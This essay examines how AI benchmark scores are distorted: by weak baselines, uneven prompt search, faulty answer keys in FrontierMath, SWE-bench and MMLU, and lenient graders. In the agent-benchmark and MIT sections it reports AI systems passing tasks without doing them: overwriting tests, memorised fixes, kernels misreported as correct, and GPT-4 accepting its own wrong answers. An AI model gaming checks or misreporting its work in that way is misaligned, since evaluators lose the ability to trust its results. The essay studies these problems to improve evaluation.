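An unsuitable prompt distorts a comparison most when it lowers only one of the scores. Suppose a researcher tests a model, trains it, and tests it again with the same prompt. If the original model handles the prompt poorly and training teaches it to cope, the score rises even if the model can't solve any more problems than before.

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a 2025 essay by Chandak and colleagues, compares the pre-training-run scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores. In several cases, the trained model scored worse than the original model did in a proper evaluation.

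One of the seven is *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct answers and also with rewards that carried little or no useful information. In one run the software assigned rewards at random, and in another it rewarded only wrong answers. The model's score on MATH-500 rose in all of them, from a starting point of 49.4%. But Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.3% from the same untrained model with a mathematics prompt and tuned settings. Shao and colleagues themselves got 68.8% by putting a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, in front of each problem. The apparent gain depends heavily on which starting score one uses:

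| What training rewarded | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 68.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 | +9.7 |
| Wrong answers | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 | +4.7 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 | +2.0 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 |

The filler text contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve the extra problems. Better formatting explains little of the increase. The share of answers in a readable format rose five points, from 78.9% with the default prompt to 84.1% with the filler, while the score rose 19 points. Shao and colleagues note that other random text did not always help.

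The last two columns may be unfair to the trained models, which Shao and colleagues tested with the default prompt. A better prompt might have raised their scores as well. In general,

apparent gain = gain at each model's best prompt + points the original model lost to the prompt − points the trained model lost to it

If the filler text is the best prompt, the original model had lost 19.4 points. If the model trained on random rewards had lost none, its real gain is 2.0 points. If the trained model had also lost 19.4 points, the full 21.4-point gain is real, but a better prompt would then raise its score to about 90%. That is implausible, since Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests.

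Another experiment in *Spurious Rewards* supports the same conclusion. Shao and colleagues trained and tested the model with three different prompts. The starting scores were 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, but the final scores were similar. Training therefore raised the score by about 14 points more with the worst prompt than with the best, mostly because the model started lower.

Shao and colleagues argue that training can bring out habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code, which rose from 65% of answers to more than 90%. They never claimed that random rewards teach mathematics. The same rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they warn that such gains on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

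Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations: a bias in the training algorithm that strengthens existing habits, the model's general strength, and contamination. The evidence for contamination is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. If memorised answers account for part of the score, no choice of prompt will make it an accurate measure of mathematical ability.

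Some training gains remain when models are compared against stronger baselines. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many published models with settings tuned for each method. Two of the models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero, kept gains of 12.6 and 15.1 points on MATH-500. The Open-RS models, which started from a small DeepSeek model that was already good at reasoning, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on competition problems but showed no significant improvement in the retest. DeepScaleR, trained from the same small model, improved clearly. Reinforcement learning could thus add real ability, but the original papers did not reliably show how much.

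### Asking for brevity: a reversed ranking on 24 problems

A prompt may also handicap large models more than small ones. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115 problems on which small models did better than large ones. He then tested three small and four large models on those 115 problems with three prompts: the ordinary prompt, one that asked for a brief solution, and one that asked for the answer alone.

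| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief solution | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

Asking the large models to be brief raised their score by 26 points and cut their median output from 197 tokens to 78. Hakim concludes that long reasoning leads large models to make mistakes on these problems. They did worse when they gave only the answer than when they reasoned briefly, which suggests that a little reasoning works better than none or too much.

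He also tested whether memorised benchmark questions could explain the results. Between 89% and 100% of the responses were unique, depending on the benchmark, and their lengths varied more than he would expect from recited answers. He manually reviewed 100 failures by large models and found that the most common type was long but faulty reasoning. He found no significant link between signs of contamination and the problems on which small models outperformed large ones. These tests make memorisation a less likely explanation, but they don't address selection or answer parsing.

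The more serious concern is that Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them with the ordinary prompt. Some of those failures would have been specific to that prompt, so almost any new prompt should raise the large models' score. The answer-only prompt also raised it, by more than 21 points. Testing the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems would show whether brevity helps in general.

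The ordinary prompt for multiple-choice questions also did not ask for the letter that the parser looked for, while the brief prompt did, so part of the improvement may be in parsing. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the parser had read 98.5% correctly. But the selected problems make up only 7.7% of the total, so if all the errors were on those problems, about 19% (1.5 / 7.7) of the responses to them would have been misread. The 512-token limit may also have cut off some long solutions.

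The reversal occurred on very few problems. Large models overtook small ones only on the 13 problems selected from GSM8K, by 7.7 points (an average of one problem), and the 11 from MMLU-STEM, by 15.9 points (fewer than two problems). Small models stayed ahead on all 115 problems combined. The study is good evidence that one prompt can make large models look worse than they are on some questions, but weak evidence that brevity changes which models are better.

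### Give both models the same effort

Comparing the best scores of two models is fair only if the evaluator searched equally hard for a good prompt for each. A developer usually knows its new model well and has spent weeks adjusting prompts to it, while an older or rival model gets a default prompt. The comparison then measures the developer's effort as well as the models. The chosen prompts may differ, but equal effort means that the evaluator tries the same number of prompts and settings on each model, chooses among them using the same items, and spends a similar amount of expert time.

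Picking the best-scoring prompt inflates a score by chance, just as reporting the best of several effort levels does, and a prompt search can cover far more options. With the same standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score among 100 equally good prompts will be about 3.8 points too high on average. If both scores come from equal searches, the inflation roughly cancels out when they are compared, but each score is still too high.

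Searching for better prompts overfits to the test when the same items are used to choose a prompt and to report its score. The filler text's 68.8% has this problem to some extent, since it was the highest of five results on MATH-500 itself. Evaluators can avoid this by splitting the items at random, choosing each model's prompt on one part and reporting its score on the other. If a prompt scores 75% on the part used for choosing and 70% on the rest, the 70% is the better estimate. However, the reported score is noisier because it comes from fewer items.

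Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning settings such as temperature separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. Testing on new problems provides a further check. LIMR, another model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored ten points higher than the original on the 2024 AIME but about one point lower on the 2025 AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such results as overfitting, though memorisation of the 2024 problems could produce the same pattern.

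Some prompts also supply part of the solution, as AISLE did when it told models which behaviour of the OpenBSD code to consider. Splitting the items won't reveal this if every prompt contains such a hint. Evaluators should publish their prompts and the number they tried, so readers can see how much help each model received.

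## Look for correct answers marked wrong

A model can answer an item correctly, in the requested format and with a suitable prompt, and still get no credit because the item is faulty. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), for which experts re-graded answers to physics benchmarks, sorts apparent failures by cause. In a model error, the problem and reference solution are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the grader rejects a correct answer. In a benchmark error, the problem or reference solution is defective. Only model errors are evidence that a model lacks a capability.

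Benchmark errors are the hardest to find, because someone usually has to solve the problem to notice them. The simplest kind is a wrong answer key. One question in MMLU asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer key listed both as falling, but an import lowers net exports and leaves GDP unchanged. Other questions are ambiguous or incomplete. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an early review of the benchmark's errors, cites questions that refer to a previous question the model can't see.

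Tests can also require something that isn't in the task instructions. A legal expert reviewed 50 law tasks for *VADE* (2026), a system that generates tasks from professional documents, and found one that gave credit only to answers stating a particular deadline, even though the deadline was irrelevant to the regulatory judgment being tested. Finally, some tasks are impossible, such as the one in CORE-Bench whose data was no longer online.

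### Why the faults show up once models are strong

Suppose a share k of the items are so faulty that correct answers to them get no credit, and a model solves a share a of the sound items. Its score is (1 − k) × a, so even a perfect model can't score above 1 − k. Scores stop rising at this false ceiling even if models keep improving.

Weak models fail so many sound items that the faulty ones hardly matter. As models improve, they stop failing the sound items but go on failing the faulty ones. With 10% of the items faulty, the arithmetic looks like this:

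| Sound items solved (a) | Score | Share of failures caused by faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 99% | 89% | 92% |

Between the last two rows, the model's error rate on sound items falls to a tenth of what it was, but the score rises by only eight points. Someone who reads the score alone would conclude that progress had slowed.

Faults are also concentrated among the failures on image questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a benchmark where ten people answered each question about a picture. It counts an official answer as disputed if at most three of the ten gave it. Of all the questions, 13% have a disputed answer, compared with 53% of those that every tested model failed. A disputed answer can still be correct, since three people out of ten can be right.

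When researchers corrected the faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by specialists, models' accuracy on those items rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on average. Models also tended to be unusually confident or unconfident on faulty items, so their stated confidence can help an auditor decide which items to check.

### FrontierMath: an error rate of 42%

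The most striking case so far is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems contained errors. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but allowed for 10% to be cautious. The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first public example problem made no sense as stated. Apparently nobody had told the problem's author until the writer of the post did, and the author confirmed that a formula in it was wrong.

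In January 2026, Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 problems. Then it used AI to review the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carries a notice from May 11 that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a human review, Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these totals:

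| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Together, the corrections and removals affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. That is four times the rate Epoch AI had allowed for and six times its original estimate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

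Comparing scores from the two versions can make progress look much faster than it was. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on Tier 4 in April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Fable 5 scored 88% in June, an apparent gain of more than 50 points in two months. On the corrected problems, the two models are about 15 points apart.

### The ceiling that looked like a limit of the models

The October 2025 article shows how a false limit on scores can mislead even careful evaluators. Epoch AI wanted to know how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 existing models could solve, so it ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Counting every run on file from every model raised the total to 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that even unlimited runs would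 not raise the total above 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time.

The later corrections suggest instead that the models had already solved nearly every problem that had a correct answer on file. Version 2 changed or removed 128 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. At most ten of those were public, so 118 to 128 of the 290 private problems were faulty. That leaves 162 to 172 sound problems, or 56% to 59% of the private set, and the models had solved 57% of the set. This conclusion assumes that the faulty problems could not be solved as written.

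This comparison of totals does not come from Epoch AI, and the match may be partly a coincidence. Some faulty problems may have been solvable, for example if the error affected only a few ways of writing the answer. Checking would require the lists of faulty and solved problems, which only Epoch AI has.

Epoch AI had also drawn ten problems at random from those that no model had solved, and run GPT-5 on each another 100 times. All 1,000 attempts failed. Epoch AI took this as evidence that more attempts would not let GPT-5 solve many more of the problems. But repeating a test reduces only random error. If a problem's answer key was wrong, every correct answer to it would also have been marked as a failure.

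By April 2026 the strongest models were close to the ceiling. GPT-5.4 scored 47.6% on Tiers 1 to 3 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.7%, a seemingly modest gain of 12 problems. If the faulty problems were unsolvable, GPT-5.4 failed only 24 to 34 sound problems, and GPT-5.5 eliminated between a third and a half of those failures.

### Do the corrections explain GPT-5.5's whole gain?

GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 about doubled. Epoch AI's newsletter doesn't give the new score. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives 72.5%, taken from another leaderboard, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75%. Digital Applied attributes the gain mostly to the corrected problems and says the model had the answers right all along.

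The published totals allow a rough test of that explanation, though the calculation here is not Epoch AI's. Two Tier 4 problems are public in both versions, so the private set shrank from 48 problems to 41. The old score of 35.4% corresponds to 17 of 48. If GPT-5.5 got the same marks again on every problem that Epoch AI left unchanged, it could gain correct answers only on the 12 corrected problems, so its highest possible total would be 17 + 12 = 29, or 71% of 41. To reach that total, the model would have to solve all 12 corrected problems, and none of the 17 it originally solved could be among those corrected or removed.

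The corrections alone could therefore raise the score to at most 29, one short of 30 out of 41, or 73%. The reported 72.5% fits 29 out of 40 better, which would mean that one problem went unscored and that GPT-5.5 solved all 12 corrected problems. But GPT-5.5 had solved at most 17 of the 29 unchanged problems, or 59%. A model with a 59% chance on each corrected problem would solve all 12 about once in 600 tries.

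A more realistic assumption is that the model does as well on the corrected problems as on the unchanged ones. Digital Applied lists old and new scores for one more system, and GPT-5.5 Pro's old score is in OpenAI's table, so the same calculation works for three:

| System | Version 1 | Expected from the corrections | Most the corrections could give | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 59% | 71% | 72.5% |
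| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 66% | 76% | 78.0% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 79% | 85% | 75.6% |

For GPT-5.5, the corrections plausibly account for about 23 of the 37 points. Chance may have contributed to the other 14, since each score has a standard error of about seven points. Different settings may have contributed too, because the old scores come from OpenAI's launch page and the new ones from Epoch AI's own runs at maximum reasoning effort. Google's system gained slightly less than expected, but its old score came from a run without the usual limit on computing.

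On Tiers 1 to 3, the corrections can explain the whole rise. GPT-5.5 Pro's score went from 152 of 290 problems (52.4%) to 250 of 285 (87.7%). That is a gain of 98 problems, fewer than the 123 that Epoch AI corrected.

Later results support the corrected key. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% on the private Tier 4 set in September 2026. To score 100%, a model must match every answer in the key, which would be very unlikely if several of those answers were still wrong. On version 1, the same model could have scored at most about 60% to 65% unless it gave some of the same wrong answers as the key.

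### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject working code

Software benchmarks have a similar problem because they usually take their tests from the history of real projects. In SWE-bench, each task is a reported problem in an open-source program. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check the result. The original developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject others that work equally well.

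OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow rise.

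The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one independently, and a further team checked every reported fault. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details the task does not specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for functions the task does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
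| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so the tests crash on a working fix that uses another one. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical routine, but its tests come from an update that repaired three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

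Models can get past such a ceiling if they have memorized the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its benchmark score. One of these tasks requires a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, a detail found in the project's release notes.

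To look for memorised solutions more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models reproduced details of some fixes or task descriptions. Gemini gave the exact change to one program from only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for leaks.

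These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points memorisation added to each model's score. Over-strict tests lower the score, while memorisation raises it. Correcting only the tests would give models credit for more of their sound work, but they would still get credit for fixes they remembered.

### SWE-Bench Pro: the replacement had the same fault

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which uses longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and describes the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

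An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then checked these tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents examined each task several times, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher decided whether it was broken. This check put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before reading the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

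One task asks for code that writes table-of-contents entries and specifies the format character by character. The example in the instructions begins with one space, but the hidden tests accept only lines that begin with two, so a model that follows the example exactly fails.

The top model's 80.3% score shows that a model can pass some broken tasks. It solved 587 tasks, but the agents and researcher judged only 531 to be sound, and the engineers only 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or at least 105 by the second. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the most common issue in tasks making up 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix.

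A score of 80% on this benchmark therefore does not mean that the model can do 80% of the tasks as described. To correct the score, an evaluator would have to rescore the model on the sound tasks alone. Adding 30 points or dividing by 0.7 wouldn't work, because either would give a score above 100%.

### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

A faulty task can also make a model's ability appear to collapse at a certain level of difficulty. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that reason at length before they answer, using four kinds of puzzle that could be made larger step by step. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to reason less, although they were allowed to reason for longer. Many readers took the results as proof that such models do not really reason.

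In one of the Apple study's puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat, under a rule about who may be together without their partner. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the study included such cases and counted them as failures. The AI researcher Alex Lawsen pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later described the paper as a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged mistakes in it, but its point about the river puzzle is correct.

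Lawsen also objected to the Tower of Hanoi test, where the player moves a stack of disks one at a time between three pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves. At roughly ten tokens per move, that is about 330,000 tokens, five times the 64,000-token limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models wrote one.

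The length limit can't explain the failures on smaller towers. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, and ten disks need about 10,000 tokens. Both leave plenty of room for reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. When they used only solvable river crossings, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. Crossings that large need a boat that holds at least four people, and with one, a simple pattern of crossings works for any number of pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still went wrong at about eight disks, even when they could work through the solution in stages.

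So the collapse on large river puzzles and the failures on the tallest towers, where no complete answer could fit, were artifacts of the evaluation. The models of mid-2025 did have difficulty carrying out a few hundred steps reliably. The study measured whether they could execute a solution by hand, which is a different capability from writing a program that solves the puzzle. All these models are long out of date, so neither the study nor the replication is good evidence about current ones.

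When accuracy drops to zero at one level of difficulty, an evaluator should check that the items at that level have a solution and calculate how long the shortest correct answer would be. Evaluators can do both before running any model.

### Faulty items can favour one model over another

Evaluators sometimes argue that faulty questions are harmless when comparing models, because every model faces the same ones. The stable ranking on FrontierMath supports this, and so does *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions. Removing 125 questions with doubtful answer keys raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two tied DeepSeek models ended up 0.3 points apart.

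But some faults favour models that respond to an unclear task in a particular way. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, found several misconfigured tasks in its own benchmark. The instructions told the agent to improve a result until it reached a stated threshold, but the grader gave credit only for exceeding it. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better. A ranking based on those tasks would partly measure how literally each model follows its instructions.

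Epoch AI's repairs to two problems in January 2026 also helped some models more than others. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that one problem had a faulty grader. When Epoch AI regraded the saved answers, it found that five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved that problem. The other problem had an error in its statement, and two versions of GPT-5.2 could solve it once Epoch AI corrected the error. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both problems, which together are worth 4.2 percentage points on the 48-problem set.

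EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a December 2026 study of MMLU by Liang Yue and Eric Vance. They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all twelve agreed with each other but not with the key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that they could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Because the models gave the same answers to these questions, correcting the keys would raise all twelve scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. An earlier expert review had corrected 34 of the 63 keys, so 29 of the errors were new.

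Correcting the 61 keys adds 1.1 points to every model's score and cannot change the gap between any two models, because all twelve gave the same answer. Only errors on which the models disagree can change a comparison, and this method misses them. Unanimous disagreement with a key is a reliable sign that the key is wrong, but it occurred for only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that the earlier review had found in the same questions, so the method missed 60% of the known errors.

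### Audit some of the passes too

Most of these audits started with answers marked wrong, which is efficient because errors in the answer key are concentrated there. But auditing only those answers can raise a score but not lower it, because the auditor either confirms the mark or adds a point. Mistakenly accepting a wrong answer also adds a point, and mistakenly rejecting a right one doesn't offset this, because that answer was already marked wrong.

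Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 items. An auditor reviews all 200 failures and overturns 30, so the score rises from 80% to 83%. If 5% of the passes were also undeserved, 40 passes should be changed to failures. The corrected score is then (800 + 30 − 40) / 1,000, or 79%, so auditing only the failures raised the score when it should have fallen.

Reviewing all 800 passes would often take too much work, but a random sample is enough for an estimate. If the auditor reads 100 passes and finds five undeserved, the estimated rate for all passes is 5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. The corrected score is then 79%, plus or minus about 3.5 points. If none of the 100 is undeserved, the true rate is probably below 3%, which would inflate the score by at most about 2.4 points.

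*From Small to Large* used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys of 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models got wrong, and 60 drawn at random from the questions all twelve got right. The questions were in random order, and the auditor saw neither the models' answers nor which group a question belonged to. It had to choose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer then defended the published key against each objection, and 125 of the 136 objections survived.

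The published totals imply that objections survived for at least 59 of the 107 questions that every model got wrong (55%), and for at most six of the 60 that every model got right (10%). The blind design makes this contrast more convincing because the auditor could not simply agree with the models. However, an AI auditor may share the misconceptions of the models it checks. The study also removed only the faulty questions it found, and it checked just 60 of the questions that every model got right, so the rise of two to three points is partly a result of uneven checking.

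AI auditors also raise false alarms. For *VADE*, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each reviewed 50 finance tasks that experts had checked. Both found all five faulty tasks, but Fable also flagged nine tasks that the experts did not confirm as faulty, and Astra flagged seven. If an evaluator had dropped every flagged task that the model being tested failed, without a human check, more than half of the exclusions could have been unjustified, and each exclusion would have raised the model's score.

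When models are compared, each one's wrong answers need the same audit. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test built on Dutch word puzzles, first reviewed the wrong answers of a few models and one human, and found some that fitted all the clues but were missing from the key. Because checking only some models was unfair to the rest, it then reviewed all other answers that occurred at least six times across the experiments, and rescored everyone with the longer key. This is much fairer, though a model that gives unusual correct answers may still lose points.

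How to apply a correction depends on the fault. If only the answer key or the grader was wrong, the evaluator can rescore every model's saved outputs. If the wording of the problem changed, the evaluator has to rerun the models, because their old answers were to a different question. For the restated Tier 4 problem, Epoch AI reran only the models that had scored above 10%, which was a reasonable way to save effort but leaves a small chance of missing a weaker model's correct answer. The evaluator should then publish the new score with a version number and the old model's recalculated score, so that readers don't mistake the correction for a gain in capability.

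## Look for failed or empty work marked right

Faulty items and overly strict graders lower a model's score, but marking failed work right raises it by (1 − p)f, where p is the share of tasks the model solves and f is the share of its failures marked right. For a model that solves half its tasks, raising f from 2% to 20% adds nine points to the score even if the model solves no more tasks.

That rise can happen even if the grader doesn't change, because f also depends on what a model does when it can't solve a task. An older model may submit something obviously broken and fail, while a newer one may keep trying until it finds something the grader accepts. The comparison can therefore be misleading even if both models run with the same harness.

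### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested the airline part of tau-bench with an agent that only returned empty replies. The benchmark tests how well an agent handles requests from simulated customers by looking up and changing bookings. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks this by confirming that the booking database is unchanged. The empty-reply agent never changed the database, so it passed these tasks and scored 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

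GPT-4o may still have been able to do some of the job. Its 35% score could mean it solved anywhere from none to 56% (0.35 / 0.62) of the tasks that required a change. It must have failed some of the forbidden requests, since handling all of those correctly would have earned 38% by itself. Separate scores for permitted and forbidden requests would show how good it was at each.

In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader searched the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database. An agent that printed the whole database would also pass those, which raises the score an agent can get without understanding the tasks to 40%.

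Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they judged the outcome and seven had flaws in how they set up the tasks. They then revised an eleventh, CVE-Bench. Some of the errors were very large:

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents could overwrite the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
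| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | A command in a log counted as a successful attack, even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (GPU code) | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its size or layout in memory | 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignored irrelevant extra text and accepted some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
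| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites had changed since the benchmark came out | 28 points too low |

The 100 points for SWE-Lancer are what an agent could gain by exploiting the fault on every task, and Zhu and colleagues do not report that any published score was obtained this way. The 31 points for KernelBench, by contrast, come from code that an AI system actually produced and its developer reported as correct.

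Even a few wrongly passed tasks can change a ranking if the scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix, because the tests missed important cases. These false passes made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

### GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test drawn from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They collected 4,550 questions from problem sets and exams, and tested GPT-4 on 288 that contained no images.

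GPT-4 also did the grading, by comparing each answer with the official solution, and gave its own first answers 90%. Zhang and colleagues then retried only the questions that had not received full marks. The score rose to 93% when they added worked examples to the prompt, 95% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, 97% when they had the model criticise its own answer, and 100% when they told it to answer as various experts.

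Like an audit of failures alone, this procedure can only raise the score. It also gives the grader many chances to make a mistake. A Chinese account of the affair, 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023), reprints the grading code, which allowed up to 15 graded answers per question, five for each of three expert roles. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, a model that is wrong every time still has a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of being marked right on a question. Multiple-choice questions made up 16% of the test, and on one with four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time.

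Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the paper on June 16 and began to doubt it within an hour. At least ten of the 288 questions lacked information needed to solve them. One asked for a comparison with an earlier problem that GPT-4 could not see. Even a perfect model should have scored no more than 278 out of 288, or 96.5%, so GPT-4's reported 100% was evidence of a fault. The students also found 14 duplicate questions, and worked examples whose questions and solutions were almost identical to those of the question they were supposed to help with.

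The students reran the first stage without worked examples or retries and had people grade 96 of the answers. About 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were either mostly correct or answers to invalid questions. If GPT-4's original answers were about as good, then to grade itself at 90% it must have accepted at least two thirds of its wrong answers. (Counting all the unclear cases as correct makes 68% right, so at least 22 of the remaining 32 percentage points, or 69%, were wrong answers it accepted.) This estimate is rough because the students had graded only a third of the answers and had not yet double-checked them.

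One author withdrew the paper on June 24, saying they had no permission to release the data. The same day, three MIT professors, all listed as co-authors, published a statement that the paper had gone online without the consent of many co-authors and despite warnings about problems in it. Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 can't get an MIT degree* quotes the statement's last line: "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The students' evidence supports the narrower conclusion that GPT-4 answered perhaps 60% of the questions correctly at the first attempt. Nobody knows how much that figure would have risen with better prompts under a sound grader.

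### Sakana AI's faster GPU code

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI made a claim about speed that failed for a different reason. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write kernels, the small programs that run individual operations on a graphics processor (GPU). Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's announcement of kernels "10—100x faster" than those in PyTorch, the standard machine learning library. But the technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, says the system sped up 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times, though some operations ran at least 50 times faster.

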